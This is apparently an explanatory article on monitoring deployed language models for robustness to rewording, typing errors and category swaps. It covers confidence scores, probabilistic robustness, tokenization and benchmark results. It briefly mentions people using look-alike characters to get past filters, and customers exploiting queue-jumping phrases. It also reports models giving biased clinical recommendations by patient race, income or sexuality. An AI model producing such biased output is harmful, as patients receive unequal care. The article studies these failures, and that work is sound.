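# Monitoring the robustness of deployed language models to rewording, category swaps and typing errors

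## What does it mean to monitor the robustness of a deployed language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Companies rent access to these models over the internet and build services on them. A model is robust if its answer stays the same when the input changes in a way that shouldn't matter, such as a synonym, a typing error or a different first name. Monitoring robustness means continuing to measure this after the model is deployed, usually without access to its internals, because the company that runs the service seldom owns the model.

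Suppose a company uses a rented model to sort 100,000 customer messages a day into "urgent" and "not urgent". A customer writes, "You charged me twice and my rent is due tomorrow", and the model labels the message "urgent". A reworded copy, "You took the payment two times and I have to pay rent tomorrow", gets the same label. A misspelt copy, "You chraged me twice and my rent is due tomorow", is labelled "not urgent". A customer who typed the misspelt version would wait in the slow queue, and nobody at the company would notice, because the result would look like any other "not urgent" label.

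A perturbation is a small change to an input, made to see whether the answer changes. The rewording is a semantic perturbation, which changes the wording but is meant to keep the meaning. The misspelling is an orthographic perturbation, which changes spelling or characters. A flip occurs when a perturbation changes the model's answer, so this message has one flip in two attempts.

### What the operator can see

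Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before it writes a token, the model computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the operator tells the model to reply with a single token, U or N. The probability of U then serves as a confidence score for "urgent". It might be 0.81 for the original message, 0.74 for the reworded copy and 0.46 for the misspelt one. Only the misspelt copy gets a different label, so the scores are useful for monitoring because they also reveal the drop from 0.81 to 0.74. However, they do not give the chance that the label is right. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, warns that a response may look confident and still be badly calibrated,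 meaning that its stated confidence does not match how often it is correct.

The provider determines whether the operator gets the numbers. Most operators have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the values set during training) or its internal states. A purpose-built classifier may return a label with a score, while a chat model returns text from which the operator's software has to extract the label. Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the chosen token and a few runners-up, usually as logarithms called logprobs.

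In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) counted how many endpoints return log probabilities on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities on request, with between 5 and 20 values per token. These endpoints covered every available model from xAI, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, and many open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Mistral families.

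Some newer commercial models do not provide log probabilities. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the feature for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, reported that it later stopped working for Gemini 3 and 3.1 from one day to the next. The code in the opening post belongs to a classifier, the kind of service described above. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt still got log probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but none from the newer models, and the reply on the forum was that this is intended: "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models".

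Whether an OpenAI model provides log probabilities, which serve as confidence scores, depends largely on whether it uses reasoning, the intermediate text that some models write before they answer. A developer in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* lost these scores when moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, and another user replied that no reasoning model had offered them since o1-preview. OpenAI partly restored them with GPT-5.1. A post in *GPT 5.2 not working with reusable prompts in responses api* quotes OpenAI's guidance that GPT-5.2 supports log probabilities only with reasoning effort set to "none", which is the default according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*.

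Even with reasoning off, token probabilities are not always available. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got the probability of the chosen token from GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4, but several of these models returned a server error when the request asked for two or more alternatives. *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports that an attempt to get confidence scores for classification labels returned an empty list after structured output was switched on. Structured output forces the reply into a fixed format. A sorting service would quite likely use both structured output and the probabilities of alternative tokens.

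For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's *Model guidance* lists "none" as a reasoning setting and "medium" as the default, but doesn't mention log probabilities. If the GPT-5.2 rule still holds, an operator who upgrades and keeps the default setting will immediately lose the scores.

Much of this evidence comes from forum posts, and some of the faults may no longer exist. An operator can check whether a particular model has them by sending a test request, and should repeat the test after each upgrade. A monitor that depends on confidence scores can stop working even when the model's answers haven't changed.

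### Worst case and random case

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, use two definitions of robustness around a single input, and the two can give opposite verdicts on the same message. Local robustness is the strict one. A classifier $N$ is locally robust at an input $x_0$, within a distance $\epsilon$, if

$$\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max N(x) = \arg\max N(x_0) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

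Here $N(x)$ is the list of confidence scores, $\arg\max$ picks the label with the highest score, and $\|x - x_0\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any one coordinate of the input. The formula means that no perturbation within the set distance changes the answer.

The formula suits images, where a coordinate can be the brightness of a pixel, but applying it to text requires a definition of "near". For rewordings, Levy and colleagues replace words with nearby ones in an embedding, a table that gives each word a list of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning. They accept a replacement if its similarity exceeds $1 - \epsilon$, and they choose $\epsilon = 0.35$, which makes the threshold 0.65. For typing errors, they replace characters with other letters of the alphabet.

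Probabilistic local robustness (PLR) asks for a share instead of a guarantee. It is the probability that a randomly perturbed version of one given input keeps the original answer:

$$\mathrm{plr}_\epsilon(N, x_0) = P_{x:\,\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\big(\arg\max N(x) = \arg\max N(x_0)\big)$$

Suppose the operator makes 1,000 random variants of the message about the double charge, and 30 of them flip. Local robustness fails, since a single flip is enough to disprove it. The estimated PLR is 970 out of 1,000, or 97%. If no variant had flipped, the estimate would have been 100%, but local robustness would still be unproven because an untested variant might flip.

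Which of these matters depends on who is changing the text. Most customers make typing errors by accident, so a random sample of errors represents the risk fairly. A customer who has discovered a phrase that jumps the queue will use it every time, so even a model with a 3% flip rate can be exploited. Levy and colleagues focus on accidental changes. RoMA, the sampling method they use to estimate PLR, assumes disturbances like a scratch on a camera lens or a faulty connection. They also point out that certification guidelines in aviation call for failure probabilities, which PLR can supply, unlike a yes-or-no result.

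A PLR figure means little unless we know how the variants were made. If 100 of the 1,000 variants misspell "tomorrow" and all 30 flips are among them, the PLR is only 70% for customers who misspell that word. If people often misspell it, the overall figure of 97% overstates the model's robustness in use. Neither definition measures whether the model's answers are correct, so a model that returned "urgent" for every message would count as perfectly robust even though it was useless.

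Proving local robustness would be better than sampling for flips, and it is possible for small networks. In formal verification, a solver analyzes the network's weights and either proves that no input within the distance changes the answer or finds one that does. An operator with black-box access has no weights to give the solver. Having them would not help much, because the problem is NP-complete and the running time of known methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Levy and colleagues ran Exact Count, an algorithm that computes PLR exactly, on five networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with around 300 neurons. It finished none of them within 24 hours. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) write in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* that verification usually fails above 1,000 neurons. Modern language models have billions of weights,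 so operators have to sample instead.

### Before release and in service

Sampling can happen at two different times. Levy and colleagues took test sentences from a public benchmark for sentiment, made up to 1,000 reworded variants of each, and ran them through two versions of a small language model. This offline test measures a property of the model on sentences chosen in advance, and a complaint about a double charge may not resemble any of them.

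Gupta and colleagues define a runtime property instead, one that belongs to the inputs that actually arrive. Write the traffic as a sequence of inputs and outputs $(x_1, z_1), \dots, (x_n, z_n)$. The run is robust if, for every pair $i, j$,

$$d_X(x_i, x_j) \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d_Z(z_i, z_j) \le \delta,$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Z$ measure the distance between two inputs and between two outputs. With only two labels this comes down to a simple demand: similar messages must get the same label.

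If a model is robust for all possible inputs, every run of it is robust too. But a run can be robust even when the model is not, because the pairs of inputs it fails on may never turn up. Robustness at runtime is therefore a weaker property, and also a more reasonable one to ask for. If someone edits a plainly urgent message one small step at a time until it is plainly not urgent, at some step two nearly identical messages will get different labels, and training cannot remove that boundary. Offline robustness over all inputs counts such a pair as a failure, while runtime robustness counts it only if customers send both messages.

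Under this definition, a single violation makes a run "not robust", however long the run continues. At 100,000 messages a day, the verdict is likely to become "not robust" early and stay that way, so an operator will want a count or a rate instead. The definition also compares arriving messages only with each other, so our misspelt complaint goes undetected if nobody else wrote something close to it that day. The alternative is to make variants of the arriving messages and estimate the PLR around each one. This also measures robustness on real inputs, but it requires extra queries.

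Testing before release is still worthwhile. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, offline methods for making models robust improved runtime robustness by a significant margin, but the models still showed considerable violations that nobody would have seen without a monitor.

A figure measured before release also becomes outdated. Customers write on phones, in a second language or while angry, and benchmark sentences may include little writing of this kind. The mix of messages also changes. For example, a failed software update can bring many complaints of a kind that nobody tested. Xie also points to changes in the documents that a system looks up, and to users who deliberately exploit the system.

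The provider can also change the model behind a running service. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and tracked the log probabilities of the first token returned. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, where a customer might expect to get exactly the published weights. They found no suspected changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

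The changes are only suspected, because no provider confirmed a particular one. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply to the researchers' questions. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI said that it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware, and it does not measure robustness. An operator who detects such a change therefore has reason to measure robustness again, but does not yet know whether it has fallen.

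Monitors have three basic designs. In active probing, the operator sends perturbed copies of real messages to the model and compares the answers. In passive monitoring, the operator sends nothing extra and searches ordinary traffic for similar messages that got different answers. With a fixed probe set, the operator sends the same stored messages and their perturbed versions on a schedule, so a lasting change in the results is evidence that the model has changed rather than the customers' messages.

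Monitoring can produce a score for one request or a trend for the whole service. If the message about the double charge has a PLR of 60%, the operator can have a person read it. If the average PLR of a daily sample drops from 97% to 93%, the flip rate has more than doubled, and somebody should find out why. Xie describes this second use as a move from "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?" An operator may well need both, because 100,000 messages can have an average PLR of 97% even if 6,000 of them have a PLR of only 50%.

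## How do rewording and typing errors change a model's answers?

The flip rate depends heavily on how an operator alters the messages used to probe a model. A program that misspells one word in ten will usually cause fewer flips than one that misspells half of them, although researchers may call both "typos". Tran (2026), in *perturber*, argues that robustness figures from different studies are hard to compare because each research group writes its own code for the same changes. Tran built a free software library, also called perturber, with 68 perturbations in 11 families. Each call applies exactly one perturbation, so two studies that use the same named change and settings can run the same code.

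### Changes of wording

The simplest semantic perturbation replaces a word with a synonym. To find synonyms, perturber uses WordNet, a database that groups words by sense, and tries to pick the sense that fits the sentence. In our complaint about the double charge, "charged" could become "billed", but a program that picked the wrong sense would write "You accused me twice". The embedding that Levy and colleagues used gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar sentences, such as "yesterday" and "tomorrow". Swapping those two words could change a message about overdue rent into one about rent that is not yet due.

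A second language model can rewrite the whole message instead. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write three kinds of paraphrase: one with new vocabulary and the old sentence structure, one with a new structure and the old vocabulary, and one without rules. With perturber, the second model can also write a formal, casual, simpler or wordier version. Another option is to translate the message into a second language and back. Tran notes that the text drifts further from the original when the second language is more distant from the first.

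Language models tend to write tidy, standard prose, so a model's paraphrase of a muddled complaint may be easier to classify than the original. Romanou and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why paraphrases had so little effect in their tests. A low flip rate on model-written paraphrases is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle the different ways customers phrase things.

Some changes affect only the format, such as putting a line break in the middle of a sentence, using tabs instead of spaces, or replacing the numbers in a list with dashes. Romanou and colleagues also pad the text by adding five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end. Customers rarely type five quotation marks, but a new contact form or email system might insert stray characters into every message it passes on.

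Some researchers also add a sentence before the text, such as an emotional appeal or a description of a persona. This is a poor test for a service that sorts by urgency. A customer who adds "I'm desperate" has given a reason to answer sooner, so a changed label may be correct.

### Changes of spelling

There are many ways to misspell a word, and they differ in how closely they resemble what people do. Here are some versions of "tomorrow":

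| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Random letter | tomqrrow |
| Neighboring key | tomorriw |
| Two letters swapped | tomrorow |
| Common human misspelling | tommorow |
| Random casing | toMOrRow |
| Space inside the word | tomor row |
| Look-alike character | tomorrow, with a Cyrillic "o" |

The last version looks normal to a person, but a computer stores the Cyrillic "o" under a different code from the Latin one. Customers rarely type it by accident, though people sometimes use it on purpose to get past a filter.

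The most careful attempt to imitate typing comes from Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. Their program, MulTypo, uses the keyboard layouts of 12 languages. It replaces a letter with one from a neighboring key, inserts a letter, deletes one, or swaps two letters, and it only swaps letters that a trained typist would type with different hands. Long words attract more errors, so it picks the word $w$, with $|w|$ letters, with probability

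$$P(w) = \frac{\sqrt{|w|}}{\sum_{v} \sqrt{|v|}},$$

where the sum runs over all the words $v$ in the text. "Tomorrow" has eight letters and "my" has two, so "tomorrow" is twice as likely to get the error.

Zhao and colleagues asked people to judge whether misspelt sentences looked natural. Out of 15 English sentences, the judges accepted an average of 10 from MulTypo and 4.79 from a program that ignored the keyboard. The difference was not significant in Arabic. MulTypo models only physical keyboards, but many customers write on phones, where autocorrect turns some errors into valid but wrong words. perturber covers some of these errors by swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there" or "of" and "off".

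Simulated typing errors may understate the harm from real ones. Zhao and colleagues compared MulTypo's simulated errors with recorded ones from WikiTypos, a collection of corrections from Wikipedia's edit history, on one small model, Gemma 3 4B. They describe the damage from MulTypo as generally lying between the damage from the recorded errors and from the naive program. But in their results the model scored highest with MulTypo's errors in 12 of 15 comparisons, so these errors were usually the least harmful. When 70% of words contained errors, the model solved 38.8% of school mathematics problems with MulTypo's errors, 16.4% with the recorded ones and 12.0% with the naive ones. However, WikiTypos also contains edits that replaced a word with one of a different meaning, which would make the recorded errors look more harmful than they are.

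A company that receives 100,000 messages a day can avoid some of this by collecting misspellings from its own customers. It would then also know how often each one occurs, which it needs for a realistic PLR estimate.

### What a typing error does to the tokens

A person sees "chraged" as "charged" with two letters swapped, but the inputs a language model receives for the two spellings are much less similar because of how software splits text into tokens.

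Many models use a tokenizer built with a method called byte pair encoding. Developers start with single characters, find the pair of neighboring pieces that occurs most often in a large collection of text, merge that pair into a new piece, and repeat this many thousands of times. The tokenizer then applies the resulting ordered list of merges to every new text. Suppose a miniature tokenizer has six merges, in this order: c+h, e+d, a+r, ch+ar, g+ed, char+ged.

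| Spelling | Steps | Final tokens |
|---|---|---|
| charged | ch·a·r·g·ed → ch·ar·g·ed → char·g·ed → char·ged → charged | 1 |
| chraged | ch·r·a·g·ed → ch·r·a·ged | 4 |

The third merge needs an "a" followed by an "r". In the misspelling the "r" comes first, so that merge never happens, and neither do the two that depend on it. A commercial tokenizer has a far longer list of merges and would probably produce different pieces, but a typing error breaks up a familiar word in the same way.

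*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports token counts from real tokenizers. Neighboring-key errors raised the count for one arithmetic problem from 48 to 63. Across 500 problems with errors in a tenth of the words, the average rose from 59 to 62.

Splitting the misspelled word "chraged" into "ch", "r", "a" and "ged" can change the answer because the model represents each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The embedding for "charged" reflects how people use that word in sentences about bills, crimes and batteries, while those for the pieces reflect the unrelated words that contain them. The model has to infer the intended word from the pieces and the surrounding text. It often succeeds, but imperfectly, so its confidence scores shift. If the cutoff for a label is 0.5, a drop from 0.55 to 0.48 changes the label, even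 though a drop of the same size from 0.97 to 0.90 would not.

Zhu and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that set how much the model draws on each token when it processes the others. When 30% of the words had swapped letters, the share of attention going to misspelt tokens ranged from 17% in Llama 3.1 8B to 53% in Qwen3.5 9B. The researchers then copied the attention pattern from the correctly spelt problem into the run with the misspelt one, and accuracy fell further in all four models they tested, significantly so in three. Restoring the numbers for the original tokens, but not the attention, clearly helped only one model. Restoring both recovered between 45% and 71% of the lost accuracy in three of the four. A plausible explanation is that correct attention doesn't help when the word it points at is damaged. These experiments used only 100 problems per model, and the margins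 of error are wide. For Gemma 2 9B, the recovery could be anywhere from 9% to 79%.

The effect of a typing error depends heavily on which word contains it. Zhu and colleagues took arithmetic problems that contained an irrelevant sentence and swapped letters either in the relevant part or in an equally long stretch of the irrelevant part. Accuracy fell by 21 percentage points when the errors were in the relevant part, but by only 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error of zero, when they were in the irrelevant part. In the complaint about the double charge, only the word "tomorrow" gives the deadline, and it appears once, so we should expect a typo there to cause more flips than a typo in "You".

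The link between token splitting and wrong answers is less consistent than this account suggests. In a controlled comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, Zhu and colleagues added neutral words to some problems and neighboring-key errors to others, so that both sets averaged 62 tokens per problem. Accuracy was 66.2% with the extra words and 64.2% with the errors, a difference of ten problems out of 500. Swapped letters split words as much as neighboring-key errors did, but accuracy was 68.2%, compared with 69.4% for clean text. In the main experiment, swapped letters had cut accuracy from 69.8% to 42.0% with the same model, benchmark and error rate, so the size of the effect depends on more than the error rate.

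A typing error can change a model's answer without splitting words into more tokens. In one of Tran's examples, changing "of" to "off" left the number of tokens at 20, but the model still changed its answer. Zhu and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on text with imitated scanning-software errors, which split words more than swapped letters did but reduced accuracy much less. They suggest this is because the resulting word pieces also appeared in the training data. An operator therefore can't use token counts to predict which answers will change, and has to test the altered message on the model.

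### Checking that the meaning survived

A flip only counts against the model if the correct answer stayed the same. Typing errors can change the correct answer as easily as paraphrases can, particularly when they affect numbers. If a program swaps the digits in "16 apples" to make "61 apples", the benchmark will mark a model wrong for solving the new problem correctly. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a misspelt number remains a valid number. When an error hit a number, 77% of previously correct answers turned wrong, compared with 33% otherwise. They treat this as a sign of fragility, but some of these models may have solved the new problem. MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged, and Romanou and colleagues protect mathematical expressions from typos. A sorting service can take a similar precaution by protecting amounts, dates and order numbers.

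One way researchers check whether an altered question keeps its meaning is to compare embeddings of the whole text. Romanou and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.962 between original and altered questions, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. However, high similarity does not rule out a small change that matters, such as a lost "not".

People, or a second language model acting as a judge, can also check whether a perturbation preserves meaning. Romanou and colleagues say it does if the correct answer stays the same and the information needed to find it is still there. Three experts checked a sample of the riskiest changes, which were typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 judged 2,400 such cases and found five failures. It agreed with the experts on 94% of the cases that both had judged. The failures involved small words with a logical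 role, as when the program split the phrase "greater than" or deleted an "of" between two quantities.

Tran's results look quite different. Llama 3.3 70B judged whether the two texts in each of 313 pairs had the same meaning. The share judged to have the same meaning was 1.00 for formatting, normalization (such as curly instead of straight quotation marks) and padding, but 0.74 for word-level changes, which include typos, synonyms and deleted function words. The share was 0.15 for a control group of perturbations that alter the content, so the model was not labeling every pair as equivalent.

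Two studies of similar changes thus report that meaning survived in 99.8% and 74% of cases, probably in part because they tested for different things. Romanou and colleagues asked whether a multiple-choice question still had the same answer, which can be true even when the text is badly damaged, while Tran asked whether two texts had the same meaning. Tran's figures also rest on six source texts, among them "What is the capital of France", so they are weak evidence about customer complaints. The judge made at least one strange decision, accepting a rewrite of that question that begins "Why did the capital of France".

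Tran also measures edit distance, because a judge will say that two almost identical texts have the same meaning. Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other, usually divided by the length. Our misspelt complaint needs three edits in 48 characters, or 0.06. In perturber, the median was 0.13 for changes to characters and reached 0.52 for rewrites by a model. A high same-meaning rate is more informative when the edit distance is also high.

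Tone is harder to judge than spelling. In medicine, researchers have studied what happens when a patient describes the same symptoms in a different tone, which is much like sorting complaints. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) starts from 800 clinical texts and uses a language model to make the patient sound more unsure or more expressive. It contains 28,800 readings by models and 7,200 by people, spread over three yes-or-no questions about treatment. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares five models with physicians on a similar task. Its perturbations draw on work by Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) on non-clinical changes to patient messages.

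The human readings make this design valuable because they show whether a change in tone should change the advice. A doctor may reasonably ask an unsure patient to come in for a visit, in which case the tone is relevant. If doctors give the same advice for both versions and the model doesn't, the model has a problem. The company in our example could run a small version of this test by having its staff sort a few hundred pairs of messages. If staff often put the two versions in different queues, that perturbation doesn't belong in the monitor.

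### How large the effects are

Brittlebench is the broadest recent test. Romanou and colleagues altered six multiple-choice benchmarks and ran them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models. The table shows some of their results. Each figure is the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under the most harmful perturbation in its family, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing, missing words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
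|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes did the most harm to the two commercial models. Typos were the worst for GPT-5, and random runs of extra spaces were the worst for Claude. Padding barely affected either model, but one form of it, putting quotation marks around the question, cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 43.5% to 21.9%. This drop seems to be the source of Brittlebench's headline figure of "~21%". Tran quotes 12% from an earlier version. Both figures are maximums, and neither describes a typical model.

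Paraphrasing lowered scores very little, except for GPT-5, and slightly raised the scores of some Llama models. The GPT-5 result is uncertain because its margin of error runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

The typos in Brittlebench are also unusually dense. By default, the program picks each word with a probability of 0.5, so a ten-word complaint would have about five misspelt words. Our invented customer misspelt two. Tran used milder, more realistic typing errors on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions, and found an average loss of 2.3 points. Zhu and colleagues misspelt a tenth of the words, one character in each, and still found losses of 8.0 points for GPT-4o and 9.3 points for GPT-5.4 with neighboring-key errors. They averaged over different benchmarks, including the arithmetic problems whose numbers could change.

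The task seems to explain part of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models with between 1 and 13 billion weights. With errors in 10% of the words, the Qwen models did almost as well as they did without errors at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a classification task. Performance on multi-step arithmetic fell much more as errors accumulated. Zhu and colleagues also found that yes-or-no questions about a passage held up better than arithmetic. These results are encouraging for a service that only chooses between two labels, although Llama 3.1 8B still lost 11 points on the yes-or-no questions.

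Models can fail in stranger ways on tasks that require long answers. When Romanou and colleagues altered the words in programming exercises, the share that Qwen3 32B solved fell from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model often understood the exercise but copied the split words into its code, which then didn't run.

The effect of typing errors also depends on the language. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, errors in 10% of the words lowered the Qwen models' scores by 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali. Gemma's score fell by 11.9% in Russian but did not fall in English. The models generally did better in languages that use the Latin alphabet. Testing a service only with English messages will probably miss its worst results.

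Real messages often contain several kinds of error. When Romanou and colleagues applied two perturbations in a row to Qwen3 8B, some combinations lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change alone. The order of the two changes also affected the results, so a log of perturbations should record it.

### Why average accuracy hides flips

All of these figures are losses in accuracy, which can be much smaller than the flip rate. If a perturbation turns 30 correct answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, the number of correct answers falls by only 10, although 50 answers have changed.

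Tran found roughly this pattern with easily confused words. Swapping words such as "of" and "off" lowered accuracy by 0.85 points on average over 1,172 questions, or about ten questions. Yet around fifty answers changed on each model, or about 4%. When "off" replaced "of" in a question asking which option is not a form of precipitation, the model switched its answer from wind to snow. Tran picked such examples because the answers changed, so they show that harmless-looking edits can change an answer, but not how often this happens.

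We have even more reason to count flips in our sorting service, because we usually don't know the correct label for a message and so can't calculate accuracy on live traffic. We can always check whether two versions of a message got the same label.

Romanou and colleagues use a different measure that also looks beneath the average. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, let $D$ be the question and let $P$ be the perturbation. The variance of $Y$, which measures how much the results vary, then splits into two parts:

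$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{between questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{between versions of a question}}$$

The first part is large if some questions are always easy and others always hard, and the second is large if the model gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others. If a model gets one of four questions right in every version, one wrong in every version, and two right in half of the versions, the total variance is 0.25, and each part contributes 0.125. Romanou and colleagues define brittleness as the second part's share of the total variance, which is 50% in this example.

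They report a brittleness of roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Brittleness is the share of variance that lies between versions of the same question, which is different from the flip rate. A model that gets every question right in 98% of its versions would have a brittleness of 100%, because its accuracy is the same on every question and all the variance lies between versions. Yet it would be far steadier than the model in the last paragraph. The researchers also ran each version only once, so they acknowledge that some of this variance may come from sampling noise. For a monitor, the flip rate is easier to interpret.

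Perturbations can also change which model looks best. A single perturbation altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. One close pair trading places is enough to change the order, so Tran's description of this as a reversal between two models overstates the effect. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same, is a better guide. It averaged 0.82 for typos but only 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. A company choosing between two models with similar scores should therefore compare them on messages with realistic errors, since the wrong one may score higher on the clean benchmark.

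### Whether newer models are steadier

Larger models' scores seem to fall somewhat less. In Brittlebench, the loss from word-level changes was 9.3 points for the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3 and 7.5 for the 32-billion-weight version. For Llama 3.1, it was 9.4 points for the small version and 7.1 for the large one. Zhao and colleagues saw a clearer improvement with size in Gemma, from a relative loss of 9.9% to 3.7%, but no steady trend in Qwen. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores on clean text but did not make them more robust to typos.

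There is less evidence that newer models are steadier than older ones. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off lost slightly more than GPT-4o from neighboring-key errors and slightly less from swapped letters (5.0 points against 6.0). GPT-5.4 is the newest commercial model among these results, and its successors may behave differently.

Studies disagree on whether reasoning, which can give a model a chance to notice that "chraged" means "charged", makes it more robust. When Romanou and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step, the loss from three kinds of word-level change shrank from 2.8 to 2.4 points, although the errors also made the written reasoning slightly worse. Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning increased GPT-5.4's loss from neighboring-key errors from 9.3 to 14.7 points. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which tests models that use software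 tools, reports that reasoning ability and robustness to noise "are not closely related". It suggests that because developers train reasoning models on carefully cleaned data, the models tend to invent an interpretation for noise instead of ignoring it.

These studies differ in their models, their tasks and how they turn reasoning on, so we can't infer from them whether reasoning would help a particular sorting service. However, they suggest that using reasoning doesn't remove the need for testing.

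Correcting the spelling before the message reaches the model is also unreliable. Zhu and colleagues tried an ordinary spell-checker, which recovered 30% of the lost accuracy on yes-or-no questions with neighboring-key errors but lowered accuracy further with swapped letters, because it sometimes chose a real word that the writer hadn't meant. When they had Llama 3.1 8B repair the text instead, accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell from 73% to 13% because the model rewrote facts that the questions depended on. Adding a spell-checker in front of the sorting service changes the system, so the operator would have to test the spell-checker and the model together.

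## What are category swaps, and why score each category separately?

Researchers use "categorical" and "categorial" for two different things. A category swap replaces one member of a category with another, such as one first name with another, to see whether the answer changes. Per-category robustness is a separate score for each class of input or output, such as "urgent" and "not urgent" messages. Levy and colleagues use "categorial robustness" in the second sense in their 2025 case study, in which two versions of one model were strongest on opposite classes. An operator can use either idea without the other, for example by reporting a single flip rate for all name swaps or by scoring each class on typing errors alone.

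### Deciding the expected result first

Any flip in the answer after a paraphrase looks suspicious, because a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning. A category swap often changes the meaning, so the operator has to decide beforehand whether the answer should change.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this approach from software testing and built it into a tool called CheckList. An invariance test checks that the answer stays the same when the input is changed. A directional test checks that the answer moves a certain way, or at least doesn't move the opposite way. For example, they added "You are lame" to tweets about airlines and counted a failure if the model's sentiment score rose by more than 0.1. Neither test requires knowing the correct label.

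Here is how this might look for our sorting service if the company also sold medicines:

| Swap | Example | Expected label |
|---|---|---|
| First name | "Emily here, my parcel is late" → "Aisha here, my parcel is late" | Stays the same |
| Brand name for generic name | "I took a double dose of Tylenol" → "I took a double dose of acetaminophen" | Stays the same |
| Product with a different effect | "I took a double dose of vitamin C" → "I took a double dose of insulin" | Becomes "urgent" |
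| Amount of money | "You overcharged me by $3" → "You overcharged me by $3,000" | Doesn't become less urgent |
| Age | "I'm 30 and my inhaler hasn't come" → "I'm 80 and my inhaler hasn't come" | Disputed |

Some staff would move the 80-year-old up the queue, and others would treat both customers alike. A flip on this swap shows that the model's answer depends on age, but the company can't call it an error until it has a policy on age. Until then, it makes sense to leave disputed swaps out of the flip rate and show the results to a person.

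The same swap can have opposite expected results. Ribeiro and colleagues tested two models, BERT and RoBERTa, that decide whether two questions ask the same thing. Changing a person's name in both questions should not change the answer, and the models failed 11.8% and 9.4% of these tests. Changing the name in only one question should make the questions different, and the models failed 35.1% and 30.1% of these tests. Both models were about 91% accurate on the ordinary benchmark. A model that ignored names altogether would get a perfect score on names from a monitor with only invariance tests.

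Ribeiro and colleagues also tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Swapping people's names changed the prediction in 2.4% to 15.1% of cases, and swapping locations changed it in 7.0% to 20.8%. These results date from 2019 and are weak evidence about current models, but the method is still in use. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's perturbations to large language models.

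### Changing who the patient is

In April 2025, Omar and colleagues published a swap experiment in *Nature Medicine*. They presented each of 1,000 emergency-department cases in 32 versions, with the same clinical facts but different details about the patient, such as race, sexuality, income or housing. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million outputs, about six per model for each version of a case.

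According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ than for the reference group. They recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ subgroups about six to seven times more often than for other groups. High-income patients got more recommendations for advanced imaging. All nine models showed these patterns, which held after statistical correction for the large number of comparisons.

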